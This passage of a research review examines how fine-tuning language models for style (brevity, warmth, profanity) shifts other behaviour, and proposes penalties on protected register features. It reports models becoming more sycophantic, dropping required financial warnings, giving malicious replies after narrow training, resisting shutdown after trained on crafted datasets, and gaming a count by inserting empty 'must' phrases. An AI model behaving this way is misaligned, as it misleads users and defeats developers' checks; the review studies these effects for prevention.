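| Answers with bullet points | 97.3% | 0.6% |
| Answers with headings | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| Median length in characters | at least 1,329 | 152 |
| Median number of sentences | 22 | 2 |
| Median number of paragraphs | 9 | 1 |
| Answers in a formal register | 93.9% | 50.9% |

Three-quarters of the starting model's answers reached a length limit. Without the limit, their median length was about 1,480 characters. The formality figures exclude answers whose endings a program couldn't classify, which made up 30% of the answers after training.

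Han then tested two kinds of behaviour that the training didn't target, starting with guessing. KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias, includes questions that can't be answered from the short texts provided. An item might describe a young man and an elderly woman in a shop where money has gone missing, then ask who took it. The right response is that nobody can tell, but the starting model named someone in 18.6% of the 8,139 ambiguous items.

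To find out whether style affected this rate, Han trained models on four versions of the answers, using the same prompts and settings for all four and three seeds for each.

| Training answers | Change in answer rate, by seed (points) | Mean | Median length of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: the original long answers | −1.39, −1.60, −1.60 | −1.53 | 1,294 |
| Length-matched: the original answers cut short | −0.58, −0.01, −0.87 | −0.49 | 1,306 |
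| Style: short, plain rewrites | +1.34, +0.46, +0.65 | +0.82 | 115 |
| Hedge-preserving: short, but with hedges and questions kept | −0.64, +1.71, −2.52 | −0.48 | 195 |

The style and neutral averages differ by 2.34 points, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 3.6. Fine-tuning on these prompts therefore doesn't by itself make the model more willing to guess. But only one of the three style runs differs reliably from the starting model, so only the gap between the two arms is well supported. The effect is also small. When Han compressed the weights of a more cautious version of the model to a lower precision, its answer rate rose by 3.1 points without any training.

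It isn't clear which part of the style matters. Han cut the original answers short to isolate the effect of length, but the models trained on them still wrote replies of about 1,300 characters. This is probably because each cut answer was the opening of a text the model might have written anyway, so training had little to change except where to stop. Training on the hedge-preserving answers did produce short replies, but the results of the three runs differed too much to support any conclusion.

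More guessing also exposes users to more stereotypes. Let $A$ be the share of ambiguous questions that the model answers, and $L$ the share of those answers that follow a stereotype. Users then see stereotyped answers at the rate $S = A \cdot L$, and any change in $S$ splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta S = L_0\,\Delta A + A_1\,\Delta L$$

The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for before and after training. In the first style run, $L_0$ was 86% and $A$ rose by 1.34 points, so the first part comes to 1.15 points. The second part was only 0.09 points, so the increase in stereotyped answers came almost entirely from the model answering more often.

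### Saying less or knowing less

The second behaviour was giving financial warnings. Han asked the models 48 questions about investments, 40 of which called for warnings under a Korean industry code. These included warnings that investors may lose their capital or that deposit insurance doesn't apply. With three replies per question, the models had 456 opportunities to give a required warning. A strict text-matching program found the warning in 27.6% of them before the style training and 6.1% afterwards. A looser program found it in 36.4% before and 14.0% afterwards, so the rate fell by about 22 percentage points on both measures.

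Han then gave both models a larger set of 192 prompts and told them how long their answers should be. The table shows the style model's disclosure rate minus the starting model's.

| Requested length | Strict program (points) | Looser program (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 characters | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 200 characters | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| 400 characters | −3.3 | −5.1 |
| 800 characters | −4.4 | −5.3 |

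The longer answers are more informative, since neither model has much room for warnings in 100 characters. Even at 800 characters, the gap was only about a quarter of its original size. Shorter answers are therefore enough to produce most of the original fall, although this doesn't prove that training caused the fall by shortening the answers.

Short answers can still include warnings. Han trained the style model further on 1,076 answers that included them. When asked for 800 characters, this model wrote 620 and the starting model wrote 1,062, but this model's disclosure rate was more than 70 points higher.

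Han can't confirm that the intended model produced each set of answers in the disclosure data, because Han's software recorded which model it requested but not which one replied.

Han distinguishes between a model's capability and its "emission", which is what it says without being asked. A low disclosure rate in ordinary use is evidence only about emission. To show that the model had lost a capability, Han would have needed to find that it failed even when the task clearly called for the warning. Other results suggest that its abilities were intact. On KoBBQ questions whose text contained the answer, the style model was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 88.2% before training.

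The hospital can make the same distinction. If its assistant stops mentioning alcohol, staff can ask it directly whether a patient can drink while taking the tablets. If it still says no, it hasn't lost the knowledge. A patient who doesn't know to ask will still miss the warning, but an instruction or a few hundred better examples may bring it back. Missing medical knowledge is much harder to restore.

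### Do warm models make more mistakes?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the hospital's target directly. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer tone without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models from 2024, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewrites.

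The test questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and disinformation. Some messages also included a personal remark or a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

| Test or type of message | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
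| Trivia | 4.9 |
| Average, with no personal remark or wrong belief | 7.4 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User expresses deference or admiration | 5.2 |
| User states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| User states a wrong belief and expresses emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above most of these averages and presumably describes the worst combinations of model and message.

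When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'. But it was already about seven points higher when the user expressed no opinion, so only about four of the 11 points reflect an increase in sycophancy.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics benchmarks, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on one of them. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, at 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. When the researchers adjusted for length, the average increase in errors was still 7.0 points. This kind of adjustment can mislead, but the difference in reply length was so small that it hardly matters here.

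The most important check was a control for tone. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the same conversations in a cold style and fine-tuned three of the models on the result. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of the comparisons. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reported about 90%, based on only two models. The comparison for the third, GPT-4o, is inexact because its cold version was trained at a lower learning rate, so training may have changed it less.

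Cold training also pushes the model in the opposite direction, so it isn't a neutral control. The warm rewrites changed the content of replies as well as their tone, because GPT-4o's instructions, which the 2025 version prints in full, included validating users' feelings and offering reassurance. In one published example, a warm model answered a plain question about who had resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in 2000. It first thanked the user for pointing out a mistake, though the user hadn't done so, and then gave the successor's name instead.

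### Tone or training data?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three models with seven or eight billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source. One version of each model learned from ChatGPT's original replies, one from warm rewrites, and one from replies whose tone depended on the subject.

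Across the trivia, misconception and medical tests, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 points after training on the warm rewrites. Most of the loss in these models therefore came from training on the conversations, whatever their tone.

Shi and colleagues also built a smaller set of 4,803 examples from the training data of tests similar to the ones they used for evaluation. Fine-tuning on warm replies to these examples reduced accuracy on the same three tests by an average of only 0.6 points. This supports their explanation that the conversations in the public ShareGPT collection were too different from the test questions.

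But the study doesn't refute the earlier one. It used multiple-choice questions for two of the three tests, while Ibrahim and colleagues graded free-text replies, where tone can affect the answer more. The study's sycophancy test could also barely detect a decline, because the untuned models already sided with the user on at least 93% of items. The larger finding about users who are sad and mistaken therefore remains mostly untested.

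The honesty results are mixed. One test measures whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Warm training on the smaller dataset lowered scores by 9 to 23 points, and models with a subject-dependent tone did better in all three families. With the ShareGPT data, however, the warm models scored higher than those trained on the original replies. The test has only 125 items, so some of these differences may be noise.

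The two studies may both be right about the models they tested. Shi and colleagues used small models and ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, who ran their cold control only on larger models. ChatGPT's original replies may also be worse training data than GPT-4o's cold rewrites of them. To settle the question, someone would need to train the same large models on neutral, warm and cold versions of the same replies.

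The reply also criticizes the warmth metric, SocioT, which compares the probability that GPT-2, an old language model, assigns to a text after phrases such as "My friend said" with the probability after phrases such as "The stranger said". SocioT's choice of the more empathetic of two replies matched people's choice only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. But empathy isn't quite the same as warmth, and Ibrahim and colleagues separately confirmed that people found the tuned models warmer. The weak metric therefore only makes it hard to say how much warmer they became.

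### Two small forum experiments

An experiment posted on a web forum tested whether training on style alone can change a model's political answers. The training data were 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, which GPT-4o mini rewrote in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. In a separate check, almost all the rewrites were labelled politically neutral, and more of the rest were labelled left-wing than right-wing. After fine-tuning on the rewrites, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers to a political questionnaire. The effect was smaller when half the training texts were original excerpts.

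Each model took the questionnaire ten times. This measures the randomness of its answers, but not how much the result would vary between training runs. One commenter also pointed out that the style identifies a particular person, and that models already tend to imitate a person whose tastes or opinions appear in their training data. The result may therefore be weak evidence about styles that don't identify anyone.

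Another commenter asked about subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from a related model's text even if the text doesn't mention those traits. This could have happened here because GPT-4.1 was trained on rewrites by GPT-4o mini. The version of GPT-4.1 trained on Wallace's own prose can't rule it out, because GPT-4o mini didn't write that prose. Plain paraphrases by GPT-4o mini would make a better control.

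*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a similar experiment with swearing. Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that appears on unrelated questions after narrow training. The author had one model rewrite factual answers about Wikipedia topics with frequent swearing, then used that model and a second one to filter out rewrites that changed more than the language. The roughly 2,000 remaining examples were enough to change Llama 3.1 8B radically.

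The author read the 75 replies that a judge model had rated worst and found about ten clearly malicious. A model trained on the clean answers produced none. Because the 75 were the worst of a larger set, ten in 75 isn't the rate for all replies. Most of the others were rude, selfish or politically radical, and the author thought they all fitted the character of a person who swears a lot.

Part of the problem was the judge, which gave a harmless but foul-mouthed reply about a seed vault 10 points out of 100. Instructions to disregard swearing reduced its bias against swearing but didn't remove it.

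A follow-up, *megasilverfist s shortform*, compared the changes inside several misaligned models and found that they fall into separate clusters. This fits the impression that the swearing model misbehaves in its own way, but the result is early.

Both experiments resemble one in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, where a model fine-tuned on outdated names for birds began to respond as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, it answered 38 when asked how many states the US has. Training on vocabulary alone can apparently lead a model to adopt the opinions and knowledge of the kind of speaker who would use it. A commenter on a related experiment suggested instead that any training answers far from a model's usual output can produce misalignment. Neither forum experiment can distinguish between these explanations, because both used styles that suggest a certain kind of speaker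 and are also very unusual for a chatbot.

### Three explanations

A change of style may cause a change in behaviour, training data may cause both, or the new style may distort the measurement.

The best evidence that style causes behaviour comes from changing the style without any training. Han's length test is a good example because the instruction to write 200 characters doesn't mention warnings. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three untuned models a system prompt asking for warmth. The models' accuracy tended to fall, though by less and less consistently than after fine-tuning. Training data can't explain this result, but the prompt also asked for validation and reassurance, so it didn't test tone alone.

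Other prompting studies find a link between style and behaviour, but an unreliable one. *FIGS* (2026) scored sycophancy separately from empathy in eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A prompt to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made seven of them too cold more often. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that more agreeable personas were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models, but most models were less sycophantic with a persona than without one. Shi and colleagues found that Ibrahim's warmth prompt cut GPT-4o mini's trivia score from 73% to 62% but raised Llama's score on simple mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because any detailed prompt helped Llama to reason.

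**Training data** is the better explanation for much of the damage in Shi's small models, since training on neutral replies caused about as much damage as training on warm ones. It may also explain part of the Korean result on guessing. When Han shortened the neutral answers, the share that included a clarifying question fell from 33.7% to 8.7%, so training on the short answers also gives a model fewer examples of asking before answering. To separate the effects of style and content, an experiment has to change the style while keeping content such as clarifying questions the same, which Han tried to do with the hedge-preserving answers.

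**Distorted measurement** accounts for some of the apparent harm in the profanity experiment, but it can't explain the missing disclosures in Korean. Han used two programs, and their results did differ more after the style training. The strict program confirmed 67% of the looser one's findings for the starting model but only 44% for the style model. As a result, the measured fall in disclosures differed considerably, at 78% with the strict program and 61% with the looser one, but it was large with both.

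Percentages can mislead even when the labels are correct. Han later trained the style model to be more careful about stereotypes, and its stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions fell from 1,397 to 535. But their share of its answers rose from 86% to 93%, because its other answers fell by a larger proportion, from 223 to 40. Someone who looked only at the share would conclude that the training had made the model more biased.

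### Would a register alarm have predicted the changes?

A developer could set an alarm to go off when any register feature changes by more than a set amount. Nobody ran one in these studies, so the table below is a judgement, based on the changes they report, of whether it would have gone off.

| Change in behaviour | Would the alarm go off? | Would it point to the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer financial warnings after training for brevity | Yes, from length and layout | Partly, since much shorter answers tend to leave things out |
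| More guessing after training for brevity | Yes | No |
| Less guessing after neutral training | Perhaps not | No |
| More errors after training for warmth | Yes, probably from contractions and "we" | No |
| More errors after training on ChatGPT's original replies | Uncertain | No |
| More authoritarian answers after Trump-style training | Yes | Only if someone recognized the speaker |
| Malicious replies after training on profanity | Yes | Partly, for rudeness |

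When fine-tuning is meant to change a model's style, register analysis is certain to detect a change, so the result is of little use to the developer. It would have flagged Ibrahim's cold models as well as the warm ones, although the cold models were about as accurate as the originals or better. It would also have flagged the Gemma model that was trained to argue, which became firmer in style and more decisive in its verdicts but showed no better judgement.

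An alarm based on rates per 1,000 words could miss the loss of warnings. Suppose the hospital's assistant writes 300 words per reply and always includes one warning about alcohol. After training, it writes 30 words per reply and includes the warning in one reply out of ten. The rate stays at 3.3 warnings per 1,000 words, but the share of replies with a warning has fallen from 100% to 10%. The hospital should therefore also measure the share of replies that contain each important warning.

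The neutral Korean models are the strongest evidence against relying on an alarm. Their answers stayed about as long as the starting model's, yet their answer rate changed by 1.53 points, nearly twice as much as the style models' did. Han reports only the length of their answers, so other features may have changed. But an alarm based on length would have missed this shift in guessing, even though it would have detected the style models, whose shift was smaller.

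## Why does one target move other properties, and what should an objective say about style?

Fine-tuning teaches a model whatever raises the reward or lowers the loss, and the target property is only part of that. Other features may occur alongside the target in the training material, the examples may all sound alike, or the training prompts may share a cue with unrelated prompts. Better data can reduce each of these problems. But even experts are poor at predicting side effects by reading the data, so a developer should also decide in advance which features of style must stay roughly the same and how much each may change.

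The studies in this section measure single words, the probability of a style, or behaviour, and none reports scores on Biber's six dimensions. The worked example of a penalty uses one register feature and one dimension score.

### Features that come with the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes unreliable once someone tries to maximize it. There are usually several ways to raise a measure, and only some of them improve what it stands for. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues cite the law because a model can score well with an automated judge through anything that correlates with the judge's preferences.

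OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a clear example. OpenAI trained its models with a reward for writing in the playful style of "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT used to offer. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI later audited, this reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT.

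The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Some of the models' answers then became data for supervised fine-tuning, which probably reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so its coding version needed an instruction to avoid goblins. OpenAI didn't publish a training run that changed only the reward, so it is unclear how much of the spread came from the reward and how much from the reused answers. Register analysis would probably not have detected the problem, since it counts "goblin" like any other noun.

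Even without a reward, supervised fine-tuning can teach a model features that accompany the target in the training data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined 10,000 examples from the public training data of Tülu 3, an open model. An automatic search for features that occur together linked maths prompts to the word "hope". Many of the answers contained the sentence "I hope it is correct".

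Changing the training method does not reliably solve the problem. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single replies marked good or bad. They set the strength of a misleading correlation in the data to 10% or 90%. The stronger correlation often, but not always, made the models worse, and no method was best on every task.

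The simplest remedy is to edit the feature out of the training answers. Another is **inoculation prompting**, which leaves the answers unchanged and adds an instruction to use the unwanted feature. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new prompts without that instruction in English, but often still used capitals.

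Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model. The loss for a single token shows how this could work. If $z$ is the raw score that the model gives to the correct token and $p$ is the resulting probability, then

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p)$$

If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.1 to 0.9, the push to make that word more likely falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

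The method has two drawbacks. In GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish also weakened the habit of writing in capitals, though this didn't happen in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The instruction also has to describe the unwanted trait. In an experiment on insecure code, a similar instruction that didn't mention the trait had no effect. The hospital therefore has to know what it wants to exclude. It can find out by counting register features in its warm examples and comparing the counts with those for the starting model's replies to the same prompts. If contractions are ten times as common in the examples, they will probably become more common in the tuned model's replies too.

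### Data that all sound alike

If every training example has something in common, the model can lower its loss by leaning that way all the time. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found evidence of such a constant bias inside 33 narrowly tuned models. They ran each model and its starting model on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between their internal states at each of the first five tokens:

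$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x)-h_j^{\text{start}}(x)\right)$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the internal state at token $j$ of text $x$, taken from a middle layer, and $N$ is the number of texts. Although the texts were unrelated to the training, the researchers could tell from the average difference what the training was about. One of the models had learned a preference for cats. When the researchers amplified the difference and asked this model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

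They also asked GPT-5 to identify what each model had been fine-tuned on. With these traces and five test prompts, it identified the general subject for 30 of the 33 models (91%). With 50 test prompts but no traces, it succeeded only 39% of the time. Much of the bias was evidently hard to see in ordinary replies.

To test whether the bias mattered, Minder and colleagues reset each tuned model to its starting state along the direction of $\bar\delta$ and left everything else unchanged. All three models in this test became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. The Qwen and Llama models became better at predicting unrelated text, so for them the bias was a form of overfitting. Gemma became worse at both.

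They tested mixing in general web text as a remedy. The fine-tuning data consisted of 40,000 documents containing false facts, and adding 4,000 ordinary texts considerably weakened the traces. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. But a small Llama model also learned the false facts less well, even with only 4,000 ordinary texts. The experiment measured internal traces of a subject, not writing style, but it is still reasonable to expect thousands of uniformly warm answers to make the hospital's letters and bedtime stories warmer too.

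An earlier study measured style directly. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, trained GPT-2 and two Llama 2 models on up to a million abstracts of biomedical papers. They had ChatGPT rewrite documents so that only the topic, the style or the facts changed. If $x^A$ is the academic version of a document and $x^C$ a casual version with the same content, the model's preference for academic style is

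$$\log\frac{p(\text{academic})}{p(\text{casual})} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log p(x_i^A)-\log p(x_i^C)\right]$$

Most of the change from training was in topic and style, and only a small part was in facts. The models learned style quickly, often within the first 10,000 abstracts, and mainly in the opening tokens of a text. Training well under 0.1% of a model's parameters was enough to teach it the style. A higher learning rate strengthened the bias towards academic style but didn't help the models learn facts. A hospital that trains its assistant on official leaflets to teach it about new medicines should therefore expect it to learn the leaflets' style before it learns the facts in them.

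Zhang and Wu also tried mixing in general text, from Wikipedia, but it reduced the bias only slightly. The results may differ because Minder and colleagues looked for traces of the training on unrelated text, while Zhang and Wu measured preferences partly on biomedical documents, where academic prose can be the correct prediction however much Wikipedia the model was trained on. If so, mixing would help keep a new style from spreading to other subjects but do less to change it on the training subject. The hospital would then get warm answers about medicines and ordinary answers to everything else, which is close to what it wants.

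### Cues in the prompt

A model can also learn to link a style of reply to some feature of the training prompts, and other prompts with that feature may then trigger the style. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced several odd habits of Tülu 3 to such links. For example, the model sometimes wrote code when a prompt merely used formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses came from a single set of coding exercises.

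Layout can have the same effect. Some of Tülu 3's training examples were tasks of extracting information from a text, with headings such as "Context:" and very short answers. Murray and colleagues gave 1,500 logic questions the same layout without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter on average and its performance fell by 14%, apparently because it stopped writing out its reasoning. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, hardly changed.

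These results are correlations, but in one case the researchers also changed the training data. About 250 training examples corrected questions with a false premise, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 also learned to reject true premises, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of these examples or adding similar questions with true premises reduced the problem. All the models still rejected more than 90% of false premises.

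The hospital can balance its own data the same way. If every warm example answers a worried patient who writes informally, the assistant may become warm whenever a prompt is informal, even if the user wants a news summary. Adding informal requests with ordinary answers would weaken that link. The test prompts should also include formal and informal versions of the same request, because a test with only formal prompts could miss the change.

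### Can people predict side effects from the data?

The remedies so far work best when a developer spots the problem before training. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues tested how often people can do this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026). They first built thousands of small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour. One contains everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

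They then showed machine-learning researchers some of these datasets and asked which of eight behaviours each dataset would produce. The options included acting distressed, resisting shutdown and writing as if in the nineteenth century. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours and any of them counted as correct. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 86% of the time.

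The model's lead is less impressive than it looks, because about 67% of the datasets made models resist shutdown, and someone who always gave that answer would have beaten the human researchers. When only the behaviour each dataset was built to produce counted as correct, the model was still clearly better, scoring 57% compared with 21% for people and 12.5% for guessing.

Ye and colleagues selected the datasets for their surprising effects, so ordinary training data should be easier to judge. Changes of style may be easier still, because a reader can see contractions on the page, though not how far the habit will spread. It makes sense for the hospital to ask a strong model to list likely side effects, then train a small trial version and measure it.

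### What a KL penalty protects

The standard safeguard against unforeseen changes is the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to a reference, usually its starting model. It protects some things well. According to *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026), the penalty helps prevent incoherent output, so removing it is often unwise. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why it also protects facts the model has already learned, including those about subjects absent from the training data. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), the penalty reduced broad misalignment after narrow training by about 95%.

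But the penalty does not protect any particular feature of style. As the formula in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) shows, it adds up changes in probability across all possible next tokens, whatever those tokens mean. Suppose a typical reply from the hospital's assistant has three places where the starting model writes "must" with a probability of 0.6. After tuning, the probability is 0.3, and the other words share the rest in the same proportions as before. The divergence at each place is

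$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.6}+0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} \approx 0.18$$

The total for the reply is 0.55. With the weight of 0.02 that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used, halving the number of firm warnings lowers the reward by only 0.011 points. Even a slight gain in warmth would outweigh that. In their experiment, necessity modals rose despite the penalty, but there was no run without the penalty to show how much more they would have risen.

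The penalty is particularly weak against habits that the starting model already has. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that a model can narrow its output to a few "shortcut" patterns with little penalty if the reference model already produces them. Suppose a share $p$ of the starting model's replies open with sympathy. A tuned model that always opens with sympathy but otherwise writes as before has a divergence of $-\ln p$ from the starting model. For a habit found in 30% of replies, the divergence is only 1.2 nats for the entire reply.

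Increasing the weight on the KL penalty protects style, but it also resists every other change. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, the penalty kept models from learning the harder versions of a task whose rules differed greatly from what they knew. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the same trade-off and combines a KL penalty with general training data, so that neither has to prevent unwanted changes alone.

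### Required, free and protected features

To make the objective more specific, the hospital can list the register features and sort them into three groups. A change in a feature is **required** if a reply couldn't fulfil the brief without it. Of the remaining features, those where someone can name a harm that a change would do are **protected**, and the rest are **free**. A feature's group depends on the kind of text.

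| | Answers about medicines | Appointment letters |
|---|---|---|
| Required | A moderate rise in "you" and "your" | Nothing |
| Free | Contractions, sentence length, emphatics | Sentence length |
| Protected | Necessity modals, share of replies with each important warning | Dimension 1, presence of the date, time and place |

The hospital can protect Dimension 1 in letters but not in answers about medicines, where it has asked for more direct address, because using "you" raises the Dimension 1 score. It has to protect necessity modals by name, because they can become less common without lowering the score on Dimension 4 (persuasion).

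The objective should leave most features free to change. Register features rise and fall together, so protecting a long list of them could also prevent the required change. A required feature also needs an upper limit, or training may push it far beyond what the hospital intended.

### A penalty with a tolerance

The hospital can now subtract a penalty that begins only when a protected feature has moved too far:

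$$J = \bar r-\lambda\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \frac{|m_k-m_k^0|}{s_k}-\tau_k\right)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward for warmth, and $m_k$ is the tuned model's average for protected feature $k$. The starting model's average and standard deviation (SD) for that feature on the same prompts are $m_k^0$ and $s_k$. The tolerance $\tau_k$ is the largest acceptable change, in SDs, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each SD beyond it. If the feature is a share of replies, such as the share with a warning, the hospital can set the limit in percentage points instead.

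Suppose the hospital compares three versions of its assistant. It protects necessity modals in answers about medicines and Dimension 1 in letters, with a tolerance of 0.25 SD for each and $\lambda = 1$. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Version | Warmth reward | Change in necessity modals | Change in Dimension 1 | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong tuning | 3.00 | −0.60 SD | +0.45 SD | 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55 | 2.45 |
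| Moderate tuning | 2.70 | −0.30 SD | +0.20 SD | 0.05 + 0 = 0.05 | 2.65 |
| Mild tuning | 2.10 | −0.10 SD | +0.10 SD | 0 | 2.10 |

The penalty moves the moderate version ahead of the strongest tuning, even though the moderate version's necessity modals fell slightly too far. The choice doesn't depend much on $\lambda$, since the moderate version ranks first for any value between 0.6 and 12. If the hospital wouldn't mind extra uses of "must", it can penalize only a fall in necessity modals.

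This is enough for choosing between finished versions, including versions from supervised fine-tuning. Using the penalty during reinforcement learning takes one more step. Subtracting the same amount from every reply would cancel out, just as shared growth did under the DeepMind length penalty. Instead, the penalty's derivative gives each reply its own adjustment. While feature $k$ is outside its tolerance, reply $i$ with rate $x_{ik}$ receives

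$$-\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(m_k-m_k^0)\,\frac{x_{ik}}{s_k}$$

Suppose the SD for necessity modals is 4 per 1,000 words. One more "must" in a 500-word reply adds 2 per 1,000 words, or 0.5 SD. If the average has fallen too far, the reply gets an extra 0.5 points for that "must". Once the average is back within the tolerance, the bonus stops.

The tolerance also has to be wider than the noise. The average of 64 independent replies has a standard error of 0.125 SD, so it would appear to move by more than 0.25 SD about 5% of the time even if nothing had changed. A running average over several training steps would be steadier.

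Some developers already use penalties of this kind for other purposes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) limits a model's critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizes them in proportion to how far they exceed the limit. The penalty works because the limit is a fixed number rather than the group's average length.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes a closer match, "corridor regularization", which tracks an unwanted trait inside the model and penalizes movement outside a band around its starting value. In one experiment on malicious answers, it did much better than a KL penalty.

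| Training method | Misaligned answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| Corridor regularization | 6.5% | 99.9% |
| KL penalty, weight 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| KL penalty, weight 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| KL penalty, weight 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |

The rates of misaligned answers varied by several points between runs, but the difference in accuracy was large. In a second experiment, a squared penalty without a free band controlled the trait about as well. The advantage therefore seems to come from penalizing the specific trait, while the band just avoids penalizing ordinary fluctuation. Nobody has tested such a penalty on register features, which may be harder to control because a model can change how often a feature appears without changing the style that the count is meant to measure.

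### The measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law applies to the penalty too. If the hospital rewards necessity modals whenever they become too rare, the assistant may start to write "You must be exhausted" and "That must have been frightening". These sentences are warm and restore the count of "must", but the warnings stay as soft as before. The score would look reassuring, so the hospital would not notice the problem. The story rewrite described earlier failed in a similar way, when the model lowered its formality score by adding filler such as "totally".

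The usual response is to keep some measures out of training and use them only for testing. The hospital could train with the count of necessity modals and test with the count of direct commands such as "Do not drink alcohol", which express the same firmness in different grammar. It could also ask a judge model whether each warning is firm, and have a pharmacist read a sample. A good test measures the same concern in a different way. Counting "should" separately from "must" would add little, because the same trick could raise both counts.

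Ye and colleagues dealt with this problem by using one judge model during their search for datasets and a stronger one, which had played no part in the search, afterwards. Of 9,119 candidate datasets, only 72% still had the intended effect according to the second judge. Some of the other 28% may have passed the first time because of weaknesses in the first judge, though chance or a stricter second judge could also explain the difference.

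Separate tests also become less reliable when they are reused to choose between models. If the hospital trains 20 versions and picks the one with the best test results, it is optimizing for the tests too, even though they were never part of the reward. It should reserve at least one set of prompts and one measure for a single check at the end.

### Should a developer resist every unrequested change?

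Some unrequested changes are improvements. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama base model on one task at a time and tested it on others. Training on code raised its score on school maths problems from 9.8% to 19.2%, while training on arithmetic raised it only to 13.4%. They suggest one reason is that the code answers were closer in length to worked maths solutions than the arithmetic answers were. A rule against all side effects would have prevented these gains, though they are gains in accuracy, not style, and a base model has more room to improve than a finished assistant.

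The same could be true of style. The starting model's prose is partly an accident of earlier training, and nobody chose its heavy use of nouns. If warm examples happen to make the assistant's explanations plainer, patients may benefit. Resisting change can also hurt performance, as in the rewriting experiment, where rewarding only low side effects left the model unable to do its job.

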